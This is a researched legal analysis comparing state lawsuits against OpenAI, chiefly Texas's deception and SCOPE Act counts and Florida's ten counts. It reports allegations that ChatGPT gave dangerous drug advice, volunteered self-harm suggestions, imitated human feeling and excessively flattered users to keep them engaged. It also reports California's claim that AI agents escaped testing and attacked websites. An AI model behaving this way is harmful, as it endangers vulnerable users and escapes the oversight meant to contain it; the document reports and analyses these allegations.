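# Texas's lawsuit against OpenAI compared with those of Florida, Arizona and California

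## How a state attorney general can sue an AI company

Between June and November 2026, at least eleven US states sued OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, each in its own courts. Florida sued first, filing the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) in Highlands County on 1 June. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits on 14 October, according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026). Texas sued in Collin County on 23 October. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026) lists two counts, one under the state's consumer protection statute and one under a law on children's online safety. California sued in San Francisco on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI,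 alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). Its case concerns AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on computers with little step-by-step direction, and a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

The plaintiff in each case is the state, acting through its attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. The state begins the case by filing a complaint (called a petition in Texas), whose contents are allegations until a court finds them proved. Because the attorney general sues on behalf of the public rather than any one injured user, the state has to prove different things than an injured user suing on their own would.

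### What a consumer protection suit has to prove

Every state has a broadly worded statute against dishonest selling. The Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act (DTPA) bans "false, misleading, or deceptive acts or practices" in trade, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's note *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026) quotes it. Roughly, an act is deceptive if it is likely to mislead an ordinary consumer about something that would matter to the decision to buy or use the product. A literally true statement can do that, and so can silence about a known danger. Texas's suit of 21 May 2026 against Meta and its messaging service WhatsApp is an example. WhatsApp tells users that their messages are private, and Texas alleges that the defendants can access virtually all of them. If Texas proves that access, it has little left to do except show that it contradicts the promise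 of privacy.

A practice can also be unfair without any false statement. Under the usual federal test, which many state courts borrow, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. An app feature that keeps children awake at night might qualify even if the company made no claims about sleep. The consumer statutes of Florida, Arizona and California all cover unfair conduct. The general ban in the Texas act does not use the word "unfair", so Texas has to tie a dangerous feature to something the company said or did not disclose about it.

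A private person who sues for fraud normally has to show that she heard the statement, believed it, acted on it and lost something as a result, but the state mostly does not. Arizona's Consumer Fraud Act bans deception in sales and advertising "whether or not any person has in fact been misled, deceived or damaged". In Texas, consumers who sue for damages under the DTPA over a misleading statement must show that they relied on it to their detriment, but the part of the act that empowers the attorney general has no such condition. In 2004, California voters required private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) to have lost money or property, but did not apply that requirement to public prosecutors. The state has less to prove because the legislature wanted to stop the misleading conduct itself, ideally before many people fell for it.

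To prove that ChatGPT caused a particular suicide, a family needs the chat logs, the person's medical history and expert witnesses who can separate ChatGPT's influence from others. A state that pleads deceptive marketing can in principle win without this evidence. It may still want it, since proof of injury supports an unfairness claim and tends to raise penalties. Some states also bring claims beyond their consumer statute. Florida's ten counts, which ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* summarises, include negligence and strict liability, and a plaintiff must ordinarily prove harm and its cause for both.

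Before filing a lawsuit, an attorney general can usually collect evidence by sending the company a civil investigative demand, an order to hand over documents or answer questions. Texas Attorney General Paxton sent Meta one in May 2026 about its camera glasses.

If the state wins, the court has several tools:

- An injunction orders the company to do something or stop doing it. A temporary injunction applies while the case is still pending.
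- Civil penalties go to the state for each violation, with no need to prove anyone's loss. Texas asks for up to $10,000 per violation, as Smalley reported in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (2026), and so does Florida, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).
- Disgorgement takes back money that the company gained by breaking the law.

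Injunctions can require major changes to a product. In its May 2026 suit against the messaging app Discord, Texas asked for an order requiring the company to set every new account to maximum protection and verify users' ages. Many such cases end in a consent judgment, a settlement that the judge signs and can enforce like any other court order.

### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the general public shares, such as safety or the use of a road. The textbook example is a factory that pollutes a river. The state does not have to show that the factory lied to anyone or that the people downstream were its customers. The doctrine is therefore attractive when the victims never bought or read anything from the defendant, as with Hugging Face in the California case. The remedy is abatement, which means ending the nuisance or paying to clean it up.

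Courts disagree about how far public nuisance law extends beyond rivers and roads. In August 2026 a New Mexico judge, Bryan Biedscheid, held that Meta had created a public nuisance with addictive algorithms and an online environment that helped child predators reach children, and ordered the company to pay into an abatement fund. Raw Story's *Meta branded 'public nuisance' and bludgeoned with 'historic' $567 million judgment* (2026) reports that $420 million of the money is for treating the harm. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it held that nuisance law did not cover making and selling a lawful product. The success of a nuisance claim against an AI developer therefore depends partly on which state brings it.

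### Which court, and whose law

A company that a state sues in state court may prefer a federal judge. It can move the case to federal court, a step called removal, if the case could have started there. If the federal judge decides that the case does not belong there, the judge sends it back, which is called a remand. Removal usually rests on either a dispute between citizens of different states or a claim under federal law. A state is not a citizen of any state, so when an attorney general sues, the argument tends to be about whether the complaint implicitly raises a federal claim. Florida's lawyers evidently expected that argument. In their complaint, they rely "exclusively" on Florida law, cite federal statutes only as evidence of public policy, and disclaim any federal claim that might be read into it.

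Moving a case to federal court can delay it for years, even when a judge later sends it back. Rhode Island sued a group of oil companies in state court in 2018, and its claims included public nuisance. The companies moved the case to federal court, a federal judge sent it back in 2019, and appeals solely over which court should hear it continued until 2023.

A company can also argue preemption in either court, because federal law overrides state law where the two conflict. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, for example, shields online services from liability as the publisher of what their users post, so a state law that made a web forum pay for a user's libel would fail. Meta tried to use section 230 against the states. Just before the trial in August, the California Attorney General (2026) announced that a court had dismissed Meta's section 230 appeal and refused to stop the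 trial.

### The companies inside OpenAI

"OpenAI" is several legal entities, and the complaints do not all name the same ones. The fullest description of them in these cases comes from an opponent of OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General, who needed to show the court why each one is responsible for ChatGPT in Florida. By that account, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit once called OpenAI, Inc., governs the rest and publishes the rules for how the models should behave. Below it, OpenAI Group PBC builds and markets the products. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside the shareholders' returns. OpenAI OpCo, LLC develops ChatGPT day to day and runs the subscriptions, OpenAI Global, LLC is OpCo's direct parent, and OpenAI Holdings, LLC owns the core intellectual property. Florida sued all five and Sam Altman, the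 chief executive. California named only the Foundation and the Group, while Texas named several entities and Altman.

Florida also uses OpenAI's corporate structure to explain the company's motive. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to work without any need for financial return. In 2019 it added a "capped-profit" company, whose investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and it removed the cap in a restructuring completed in October 2025. Florida notes in its complaint that a December 2024 plan would also have ended the nonprofit's oversight. But Florida describes the Foundation as the governing parent today, and its case against the Foundation depends on that.

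### The precedent: the states against Meta

Much of the case against ChatGPT follows a pattern that the states had already tried on Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Bipartisan Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes the states' theory that Meta deliberately designed its platforms to exploit young users' vulnerabilities and foster compulsive use, and that it knew about the harm but deceived users, parents and the public. In the terms used above, the design claim is about unfairness and the concealment claim is about deception. The states also alleged that Meta had collected data from children under 13 without parental consent, which would breach the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. They filed that case in federal court in October 2023, while the suits against OpenAI have gone to state courts.

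New Mexico sued Meta on its own and got to trial first. In March 2026 a jury found that the company had violated the state's consumer protection law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation. Judge Biedscheid's nuisance ruling came from a second trial in the same dispute. Meta said it would appeal that ruling.

In June the court refused Meta's request to end the larger case without a trial, and the trial began in Oakland, California, on 18 August. The two sides settled in its second week, on 26 August, and Meta denied wrongdoing. Reports differ on how many states brought the case. *Meta to pay Texas $1 billion in child safety case* (ABC13 Houston, 2026) gives 33, while *Meta settles 29-state youth case for up to $16.68bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Meta Reaches $18B Settlement With States* (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press) give 29. The lower number seems safer for the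 case as it stood at trial.

Besides paying money, Meta must give users under 18 a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6am, and only a parent can lift either, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). An independent auditor will monitor compliance and may report concerns directly to the attorneys general. Meta also accepts an injunction against further misleading statements about its safety features. The settlement still needed court approval when the states announced it.

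News reports attach very different sums to "the Meta case", because they are describing different events.

| Sum | Case | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $375 million | New Mexico, child safety | Jury verdict under the consumer protection law, March 2026 | Raw Story |
| $567 million | New Mexico, child safety | Judge's public nuisance ruling, 6 August 2026 | Raw Story |
| $942 million | New Mexico, child safety | The verdict and the ruling added together | Raw Story |
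| Up to $16.68 billion (often rounded to $16.7 billion) | The 29 states' federal case | Settlement figure in the court papers, 26 August 2026 | Stanciuc |
| Up to $17.1 billion | 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories | The states' own figure for the settlement, 26 August 2026 | Illinois Attorney General |
| Over $1 billion | Texas alone | Separate settlement, 26 August 2026 | ABC13 Houston |
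| Up to $18 billion | 48 states | The total that the Associated Press reported | Ortutay and colleagues |

The $18 billion is evidently the multistate settlement plus the Texas one, since 47 states and Texas make 48 and the amounts add up. The gap between $16.68 billion and $17.1 billion is harder to explain. More states joined the settlement than had sued in Oakland, and the Georgia Attorney General's *Carr Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement in History* (2026) mentions that the settlement also resolves older claims about Facebook data that reached the firm Cambridge Analytica. Either fact could explain the gap, though neither announcement makes that connection.

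In a separate case, a judge in October ordered Meta to pay New Mexico a still larger sum, $25 billion, after a jury found that the company had deceived Facebook users about privacy and content moderation (Scripps News, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, 2026). The case, which was not about child safety, shows how much a deception claim alone can cost a company.

It is uncertain how much the Meta cases will help states against OpenAI. A settlement does not decide any question of law, and a trial court's ruling in New Mexico does not bind a judge in Texas or Arizona. Raúl Torrez, the New Mexico attorney general who won there, complained afterwards that his state's consumer statute had not been updated since 1970 and "was built for a totally different world". Still, the cases showed that a jury will punish a technology company under such a statute, and that a company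 facing trial will agree to redesign its product. Of the four states, California helped lead the Oakland case, Arizona joined the settlement, Texas negotiated separately, and Florida rejected the settlement as too lenient on Meta.

The Meta cases were also slow. The attorneys general began investigating in 2021, sued in 2023 and reached a trial in 2026. By comparison, Florida's complaint against OpenAI lists one new flagship model in March 2026 and another in April.

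## Texas, October 2026: deceptive safety claims and a children's online safety law

Attorney General Ken Paxton's 67-page petition names six OpenAI entities and Altman, according to Radar Digital's *Texas sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT risks* (2026). Texas argues that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe and reliable while it knew of the dangers. It attributes the growth in the company's value, from about $17 billion to over $1.4 trillion in four years, to "a web of deceit and the exploitation of users". The petition opens with a remark that Texas says Altman made in 2015, that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there will be great companies in the meantime. The remark is weak evidence of what OpenAI knew about ChatGPT, because it was about AI in general and came seven years before the product.

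Texas brings its first count under the DTPA and its second under the Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment (SCOPE) Act, which puts duties on certain online services that minors use. Neither count is based on the state's general AI statute, in force since January 2026.

### The deception count

The DTPA bans deceptive practices in general and also lists many specific ones. Two of the listed practices fit this case. One is claiming that a product has characteristics or benefits it lacks, and the other is withholding a known fact to get a consumer to agree to a deal she would otherwise have refused. When the attorney general sues, the list is only a guide. Under the act, judges should also consider how the Federal Trade Commission and the federal courts have interpreted the similar federal ban, so Texas can draw on decades of advertising cases.

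Paxton's office reads the act very broadly. *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos*, by the lawyers Bracewell and Syed (2026), describes the state's position as being that a deceptive practice need not involve any consumer, let alone one who relied on it or was harmed by it. On that view, the state can compare any public statement by a technology company with what the company actually does. This matters because most people use ChatGPT without paying, and OpenAI could object that someone who buys nothing is not a consumer. The act's definition of trade helps Texas because it includes distributing a service as well as selling one.

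Texas makes several allegations under this count, and they differ a good deal in how easily a court could test them.

The state alleges that OpenAI failed to warn users of ChatGPT's dangers. If Texas relies on the list, it has to prove both that OpenAI knew of a danger and that it stayed silent to win users. OpenAI's own publications help prove that it knew. In August 2025 the company wrote that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can weaken over long conversations. That October it estimated that each week about 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. But these publications also weaken the claim that OpenAI stayed silent. Texas would probably reply that few users read the company's blog, and that ChatGPT had been on the market for nearly three years when these publications appeared.

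The state also alleges that ChatGPT "promotes self-harm to users while falsely representing its safety". This allegation depends heavily on the wording of the statements at issue, because courts have long separated factual claims from sales talk. An assurance that a product is "safe" may count as sales talk, which would weaken Texas's claim. A statement that the model refuses to give instructions for self-harm is a factual claim, because a court can check it against chat logs. Texas may not accept the distinction. Bracewell and Syed found that under the state's approach even "old, obscure or subjective statements" can violate the act, and they cite its petition against the gaming platform Roblox as an example.

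Texas alleges that the product "functions unreliably while falsely representing that reliability". Paxton's press release adds that "professionals have suffered public humiliation", probably a reference to cases like that of two New York lawyers whom a federal judge fined in 2023 after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. OpenAI can point to the line under the chat box, which tells users that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. In advertising law, whether a small notice corrects a bolder advertisement elsewhere usually depends on what an ordinary reader would understand from the two together.

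Texas has used the DTPA to challenge reliability claims before. In September 2024 Paxton settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. Pieces had advertised a severe error rate below one in 100,000, and Texas alleged that the figure was probably wrong. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it calculated any such number. The reliability claim against OpenAI will be easier to win if Texas can point to a similarly precise statement.

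The most unusual allegation is that ChatGPT "falsely represents itself as having human emotions and characteristics" to gain users' trust and keep them engaged. The allegedly misleading statements are ChatGPT's own replies, which differ in every conversation, rather than advertisements. Texas had already tried a version of this theory in 2025, when Paxton sent investigative demands to companies whose chatbots offered something like mental health support. The law firm Hudson Cook summarised the concern: children might believe they were receiving real therapy when the replies were generic and served to harvest data.

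Some of the record supports Texas on engagement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a model update that had made the model excessively flattering, and the company admitted that it had given too much weight to users' short-term approval. Yet ChatGPT normally identifies itself as an AI system when asked directly. To win, Texas would have to persuade a court that warm, first-person language misleads people who know they are typing to a machine. That seems more plausible for a lonely 13-year-old than for an adult, so this claim may depend on the children's part of the case.

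Texas also alleges that OpenAI offered content unsuitable for children without adequate age verification. This allegation is a weaker fit for the DTPA than the others, because the act's general ban does not cover practices that are merely unfair. Texas needs to show that the content contradicts a promise OpenAI made, or that OpenAI concealed a danger from parents.

Of the accusations in the press release, the claim that users "have lost critical thinking skills" has the weakest support. The best-known research behind the idea is a 2025 experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. Those who used ChatGPT showed weaker connections between brain regions as they wrote and remembered less of their own essays. The experiment covered one kind of task in a small group and did not establish that anybody lost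 a skill.

### The deaths that Texas cites

Texas relies heavily on three incidents in its petition, and the AI news site Bot Mutiny notes that all three were already the subject of other lawsuits.

Sam Nelson, whom Texas describes as a Texas teenager, died in 2025. According to a suit by his parents, ChatGPT had told him it was safe to combine kratom, a plant-based drug with opioid-like effects, and the sedative Xanax. Florida's complaint makes the same allegation, and PPC Land's account of that complaint gives his age as 19, so he was an adult when he died. His death is relevant to whether ChatGPT was as safe and reliable as OpenAI claimed, but it does little to support an order that would keep only minors from using it.

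The second incident is a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people and injured six. Phoenix Ikner, the student charged in the shooting, asked ChatGPT questions beforehand, according to a complaint by a victim's widow.

The third was in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, in February 2026. Texas states that Jesse Van Rootselaar killed nine people there after extensive conversations with ChatGPT. Police counted eight victims, so the figure seems to include the shooter, who also died. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account in June 2025 over its violent content but had not told the police. The company said the activity had not met its threshold for a referral, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. In April 2026 victims' relatives sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging, according to the Miami Herald, that the company knew eight months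 before the attack that the shooter was planning it.

The province of British Columbia has also sued OpenAI and Altman, in federal court in San Francisco. It argues that OpenAI could have prevented the shooting by warning the police. Because this claim concerns a duty to alert the authorities about one dangerous user, it could succeed even if OpenAI did not mislead the public about its product, as Texas alleges.

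A shooting in Canada can show that OpenAI's safeguards failed, and if OpenAI had described those safeguards as effective, the failure becomes evidence of deception. But the shooting does not directly show that an advertisement in Texas was false. The incidents would also matter if Texas wins, because judges and juries setting DTPA penalties consider how serious the violation was. For now, Texas is largely repeating what other plaintiffs have alleged. Pascal Hetzscholdt, a commentator broadly sympathetic to the suit, concluded that several of the allegations "lack robust evidence or face legal weaknesses" (Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Texas's lawsuit raises credible concerns about OpenAI's misleading safety claims*).

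### The children's safety count

The Texas legislature passed the SCOPE Act in 2023 as House Bill 18, and it took effect in September 2024 as chapter 509 of the state's Business and Commerce Code. A company must have each person register an age before opening an account. Anyone who registers as under 18 becomes a "known minor", and the company may collect and use that minor's personal data only within limits. The Texas Attorney General explained when announcing investigations under the act that a company may not share or sell this data without a parent's permission. A parent who wants to supervise the account must prove their identity and their relationship to the child. The company must then give the verified parent tools to control the account.

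The act treats a violation as a deceptive practice under the DTPA, so the same penalties apply. In the first suit under the act, against TikTok in 2024, Texas asked for up to $10,000 per violation and complained chiefly about missing parental tools, according to Kelley Drye's *Texas AG Sues TikTok in First Lawsuit Brought Under SCOPE Act*.

The table compares the act's main duties with what Texas alleges about ChatGPT. The last column gives the preliminary rulings by Robert Pitman, a federal trial judge in Austin who heard two challenges to the act.

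| Duty | Texas's allegation about ChatGPT | Judge Pitman's rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Have each person register an age before opening an account | The free version has no age check; the paid version asks for an age but does not verify it | Left in force |
| Verify a parent's identity and relationship to the child | OpenAI neither asks for this information nor checks it | Left in force |
| Give verified parents tools to control the account and the child's data | The required tools are missing, including one to limit the sharing or sale of data | Left in force |
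| Keep known minors away from material that promotes suicide, drug abuse and similar harms | Texas complains of such material mainly under the DTPA | Blocked, August 2024 |
| Limit targeted advertising to known minors | Not a reported part of the count | Blocked, February 2025 |
| Verify ages where over a third of a service's material is sexual material harmful to minors | Not a reported part of the count | Blocked, February 2025 |

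Texas's allegation about age is weaker than it first appears. The state alleges that the free version "has no gatekeeping or age verification mechanism whatsoever" and that the paid version only "nominally" asks about age. But the duty in the first row is to register an age, which the user can do by typing in a date of birth. The only duty to verify a user's age is in the last row, and Pitman blocked that provision. Since April 2024 people have also been able to use ChatGPT without an account. Children can therefore use it freely, as Texas complains, but a rule about opening accounts may not apply to people who use ChatGPT without one.

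OpenAI had already responded to this allegation in June, when Florida made it in nearly the same words. In a statement that ABC 17 News reported at the time, the company pointed to an age prediction tool. The tool estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the times of day the account is active, and it applies a more protective version of ChatGPT when it is unsure. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that there is no mechanism "whatsoever", although the tool predicts age rather than verifying it and will misclassify some people. The tool could also increase OpenAI's duties, because a company that has concluded that a user is probably 15 may find it difficult to deny that the user is a known minor.

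The allegation about parents looks stronger. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls that let a parent and a teenager link their accounts by invitation. The parent can then set quiet hours, switch off features and keep the teenager's conversations out of model training. The process does not confirm that the person who sends the invitation is the teenager's parent, and the teenager can end the link, although the parent gets a notice. If the act applies to ChatGPT, OpenAI has probably not met its requirements on this point.

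To show how many young people are at risk, Texas cites a report by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families. The report found that one in three teenagers use AI chatbots for social interaction and relationships. That figure covers chatbots in general, not just ChatGPT. In October 2026, Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT itself an "Unacceptable Risk" for teenagers.

### Whether the act covers ChatGPT

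Texas may have a harder time showing that the act applies at all. Apart from the provision on sexual material, chapter 509 covers only services that let users interact socially with each other, create a public or semi-public profile, and post content that other users can see. The legislature was describing social media. Someone who asks ChatGPT for help with an essay is interacting with a program, and no other user sees the exchange.

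Texas can point to ChatGPT's group chats, added in November 2025, in which several people and the chatbot share one conversation and each participant sets up a small profile with a name and a picture. Users can also publish links to their conversations and offer customised versions of the chatbot to others. A court reading the three conditions literally might find them all met. But the group chats came three years after ChatGPT's launch, so this argument would do little for claims about earlier violations, and a court might well consider them a minor part of a product that people mostly use alone. Character.AI, where users publish chatbot characters for one another, fits the conditions much more easily.

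The act also exempts a service that mainly provides content "generated or selected" by the company itself, if any chat or comment function is incidental. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT's answers are such content. But if it tells a Texas judge that it generates the answers, it can hardly rely on section 230, which covers only what other people post.

Texas has also been inconsistent about the act's scope. When Paxton opened investigations of Character.AI and fourteen other companies in December 2024, the announcement said the act's protections extended to minors' use of AI products. In defending the act in federal court, the state has described it more narrowly. Texas told the appeals court that the law is narrow and that its challengers were attacking a much broader statute that does not exist, according to MLex's *Texas AG files reply in support of overturning injunction against SCOPE Act*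 (2025). A year later its lawyers wrote that the act "regulates social-media companies' own speech and expressive products", in a filing that MLex's *Texas asks US appeals court to revisit challenge to SCOPE Act* (2026) quotes. OpenAI's lawyers will surely cite both statements to the judge in Collin County. The text of the act seems to favour OpenAI where the case concerns an ordinary conversation between one person and ChatGPT.

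The second of those filings, from 28 August 2026, also bears on whether the act survives. Texas asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that section 230 should not protect companies from responsibility for "their own expressive choices". It had evidently lost on that point, at least in part. Pitman's two injunctions did not block the duties that Texas now invokes against OpenAI. He blocked the rules that required companies to screen what minors see, mainly because they restricted lawful speech, whereas the duties about registration and parents regulate accounts more than content. A broader ruling on appeal could still weaken the second count. If Texas persuades the judges that the act concerns a company's own speech, the act avoids section 230 but conflicts more directly with the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

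### The orders Texas wants

Texas has asked for both a temporary and a permanent injunction. Smalley and Radar Digital describe several terms. Under them, OpenAI would have to:

- stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Texas, and introduce adequate age verification;
- release no new AI model to Texas users until "an independent third-party evaluator, approved by the Court" has reviewed its safeguards and approved it;
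- ensure that ChatGPT does not advise anyone on suicide, disordered eating or violent acts;
- restrict features that encourage compulsive use.

The state also wants civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each DTPA violation, disgorgement and its legal fees, and it has asked for a jury. In the petition, Texas puts the monetary relief at more than $1 million. This is the highest of a few standard brackets that Texas court rules make plaintiffs choose from, not an estimate of what the case is worth.

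The ban on minors would go further than the usual remedy for either count. The SCOPE Act is based on the assumption that children will use online services, and it gives their parents ways to supervise them, so a company that violated it would usually have to build the missing tools. The usual remedy for deceiving the public is to stop the false statements or add a warning. Texas would have to convince the judge that nothing less than excluding minors would work. A ban would also make age verification far more important than it is under the act, because OpenAI could not keep minors out without checking the age of every adult in Texas who wanted to use ChatGPT.

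The order on new models is even further from the two statutes, neither of which mentions approval before release. To justify it, Texas would have to argue that OpenAI has misled Texans about safety before and would do so again with the next model. A court might also struggle to run such an approval system. As drafted, the order covers every new model for Texas users, including one that only improves image editing or one that is safer than the model it replaces.

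### Paxton's campaign, Musk and the other suits

Paxton, the Republican nominee for US Senate, filed the suit eleven days before the 3 November election. Smalley described the race as close. In *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, Klibanoff (2026) called the case the latest in a flurry of lawsuits against technology companies and other corporations. Some of the earlier suits also came shortly before a vote. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Paxton sued Discord on a Friday in May, four days before his primary runoff against Senator John Cornyn. He also sued Netflix, Meta and WhatsApp within days of that suit, according to Crowell & Moring.

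Texas's decision to sue OpenAI over the safety of children, but not its rival Elon Musk, invites the suspicion that the state chooses its targets for political reasons. Musk, who helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018, now competes with it through his own chatbot, Grok. Klibanoff reported that he was "fueling" Attorney General Paxton's Senate campaign. She also reported that Grok had been criticized for letting users make sexual deepfakes from photographs, including photographs of children, and that California's attorney general had opened an investigation while Texas had taken no action against Musk. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had earlier called Grok a perfect test of whether Texas leaders would enforce the state's AI laws.

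There is good evidence on the other side. Paxton was bringing large cases against technology companies well before this campaign. Meta agreed in July 2024 to pay Texas $1.4 billion over facial recognition, and the investigation of Character.AI began that December. Bloomberg Government's *Snap Hit With Texas AG Suit Over Addictiveness, Teen Safety* reported that his February 2026 suit against Snap used the same two statutes in the same county. Attorneys general with no evident tie to Musk have also sued OpenAI, including Arizona's, a Democrat. Even a proven campaign motive would not make OpenAI's statements true, and American courts rarely dismiss a civil case because the government could also have sued someone else. The Musk connection is a better reason to ask why Texas has not investigated Grok than to dismiss its allegations about ChatGPT.

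Private lawyers are doing part of the work for Texas. Klibanoff names Ashley Keller, who often represents the state in such cases, and Tony Buzbee, who defended Paxton at his impeachment in 2023. Keller also represents Florida against OpenAI (Top Class Actions, 2026), which helps to explain why passages in the two states' complaints are nearly identical. States commonly hire outside firms for cases of this size because their own offices cannot match a large company's legal budget. Such firms often work for a share of the money recovered, which gives them more reason to pursue penalties than changes to the product.

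An OpenAI spokesperson told Smalley that the company works with experts to improve ChatGPT and add safeguards, and that it wants to work with Texas and other states on rules for the whole industry, not just one company. In court, OpenAI could try the same argument as Netflix, which Paxton also sued in Collin County. According to the newsletter Next TMT, Netflix has argued that a court there has no jurisdiction over decisions that its executives made in California. This argument would be more promising for Altman personally than for companies that serve large numbers of Texans.

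By early December 2026, news outlets had reported no ruling in the case, including on the temporary injunction. Paxton gave up the attorney general's office to run for the Senate, so a successor will take over the suit in January 2027 and decide how aggressively to pursue it.

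## Florida, June 2026: the first state complaint

Much of Texas's case first appeared in the 83-page complaint that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed on 1 June (case 2026-CA-000295). Florida brought ten counts to Texas's two, and accuses OpenAI of carelessness and selling a defective product as well as dishonesty. The complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's parental controls page, which carries the slogan "Built with safety in mind". Florida answers the slogan with "Not so", according to Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026).

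Four counts rest on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (FDUTPA), the state's consumer protection statute. Five rest on common law, the rules judges have built up case by case, and the nuisance count rests on both statute and common law.

| Count | What Florida must prove | Main facts it offers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unfair practices (FDUTPA) | Substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh, or conduct that offends public policy and is immoral or injurious | No age check on the free version, features that encourage compulsive use, too little safety testing |
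| 2. Unconscionable practices (FDUTPA) | Users had no meaningful choice, and the terms unreasonably favoured OpenAI | Take-it-or-leave-it terms of use |
| 3. Deceptive practices (FDUTPA) | A statement or omission likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, to the consumer's detriment | Claims about safety and reliability, replies that imitate human feeling |
| 4. Children's data (FDUTPA) | A breach of federal rules on children's privacy | Data collection from children under 13 without parental consent |
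| 5. Negligence | A duty of care, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused | Rushed testing, missing warnings |
| 6. Gross negligence | The same, plus conscious disregard for people's safety | Internal warnings that Altman allegedly overrode |
| 7. Strict liability, design defect | An unreasonably dangerous design that caused injury | Unprompted suggestions about self-harm and violence |
| 8. Strict liability, failure to warn | A danger that OpenAI knew or should have known about, no adequate warning, and resulting injury | No warning about self-harm advice or dependence |
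| 9. Fraudulent misrepresentation | A statement OpenAI knew was false, on which people relied and came to harm | "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" |
| 10. Public nuisance | Harm to public health or annoyance to the community | Violence, self-harm and their costs to the state |

Every count names the five OpenAI companies, and every count except fraud also names Altman. A chief executive is not automatically liable for what his company does, so Florida has to show that Altman was personally involved. It alleges that he chose which features to release and overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o, the model OpenAI launched in May 2024.

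### The consumer protection counts

To support its deception count, Florida points to OpenAI's advertising. One campaign showed ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm, and another showed it helping a family tamale business. Altman likened GPT-5 to a team of "Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Florida alleges that the advertisements do not mention that ChatGPT makes mistakes. It cites an international study, led by public broadcasters, in which about 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news had significant problems.

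OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, after the main deaths in the complaint, so a safety slogan on the page about those controls probably did not mislead the people who died or their parents. It could still have misled Florida parents in 2026, which would be enough for a civil penalty if Florida shows that the violation was willful. Under FDUTPA, that only requires showing that the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

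The unfairness count is probably more useful to Florida because it does not depend on any slogan. Unlike Texas, Florida can attack the lack of age checks directly. But it must also address ChatGPT's benefits. The Florida Attorney General asserts several times that the harms outweigh the benefits but does not try to measure them, and OpenAI can argue at length that a product hundreds of millions of people choose to use is valuable to them.

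The unconscionability count looks like the weakest of the four. The doctrine is about oppressive contracts, but Florida quotes no oppressive term. It argues instead that OpenAI misleads people about safety, which repeats the deception count.

The data count borrows from the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, the federal law at issue in the Meta case. Florida says it is not suing under that act, only treating a breach of it as unfair under state law. The act covers services directed at children and companies with "actual knowledge" that they are collecting a child's data. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT, and infers OpenAI's knowledge largely from public reports about children's use of chatbots. But knowing that some users are children is different from knowing that a particular user is one. OpenAI's age prediction tool does not establish that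 knowledge either, since it estimates whether someone is under 18, not under 13. Florida's stronger points are that a child can enter a false date of birth and that data collection begins before anyone creates an account.

### ChatGPT as a defective product

FDUTPA does not apply to claims for personal injury or death. Florida's complaint describes many deaths, so the state needs another law to seek compensation for them, which is one reason for the product counts.

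A person injured by a badly designed ladder has to show that the ladder was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that the manufacturer lied about it or was careless. Florida's courts have allowed bystanders to make such claims since 1976. Applied to ChatGPT, the rule could cover someone who never saw an OpenAI advertisement, or someone hurt by a user. It would also put more pressure on OpenAI to change ChatGPT's design, because the company could answer a deception claim by rewriting its marketing but could not fix a dangerous design that way.

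Florida argues that ordinary users do not expect a chatbot to volunteer suggestions about self-harm, and that the design's risks exceed its benefits. It also argues that OpenAI could have built a safer chatbot by leaving out the harmful features, but it does not describe that chatbot in any detail. This may not matter much, because Florida's Supreme Court held in 2015 that a plaintiff need not prove a safer alternative existed. OpenAI's withdrawal of an excessively flattering update in April 2025 also suggests that a less flattering version was feasible.

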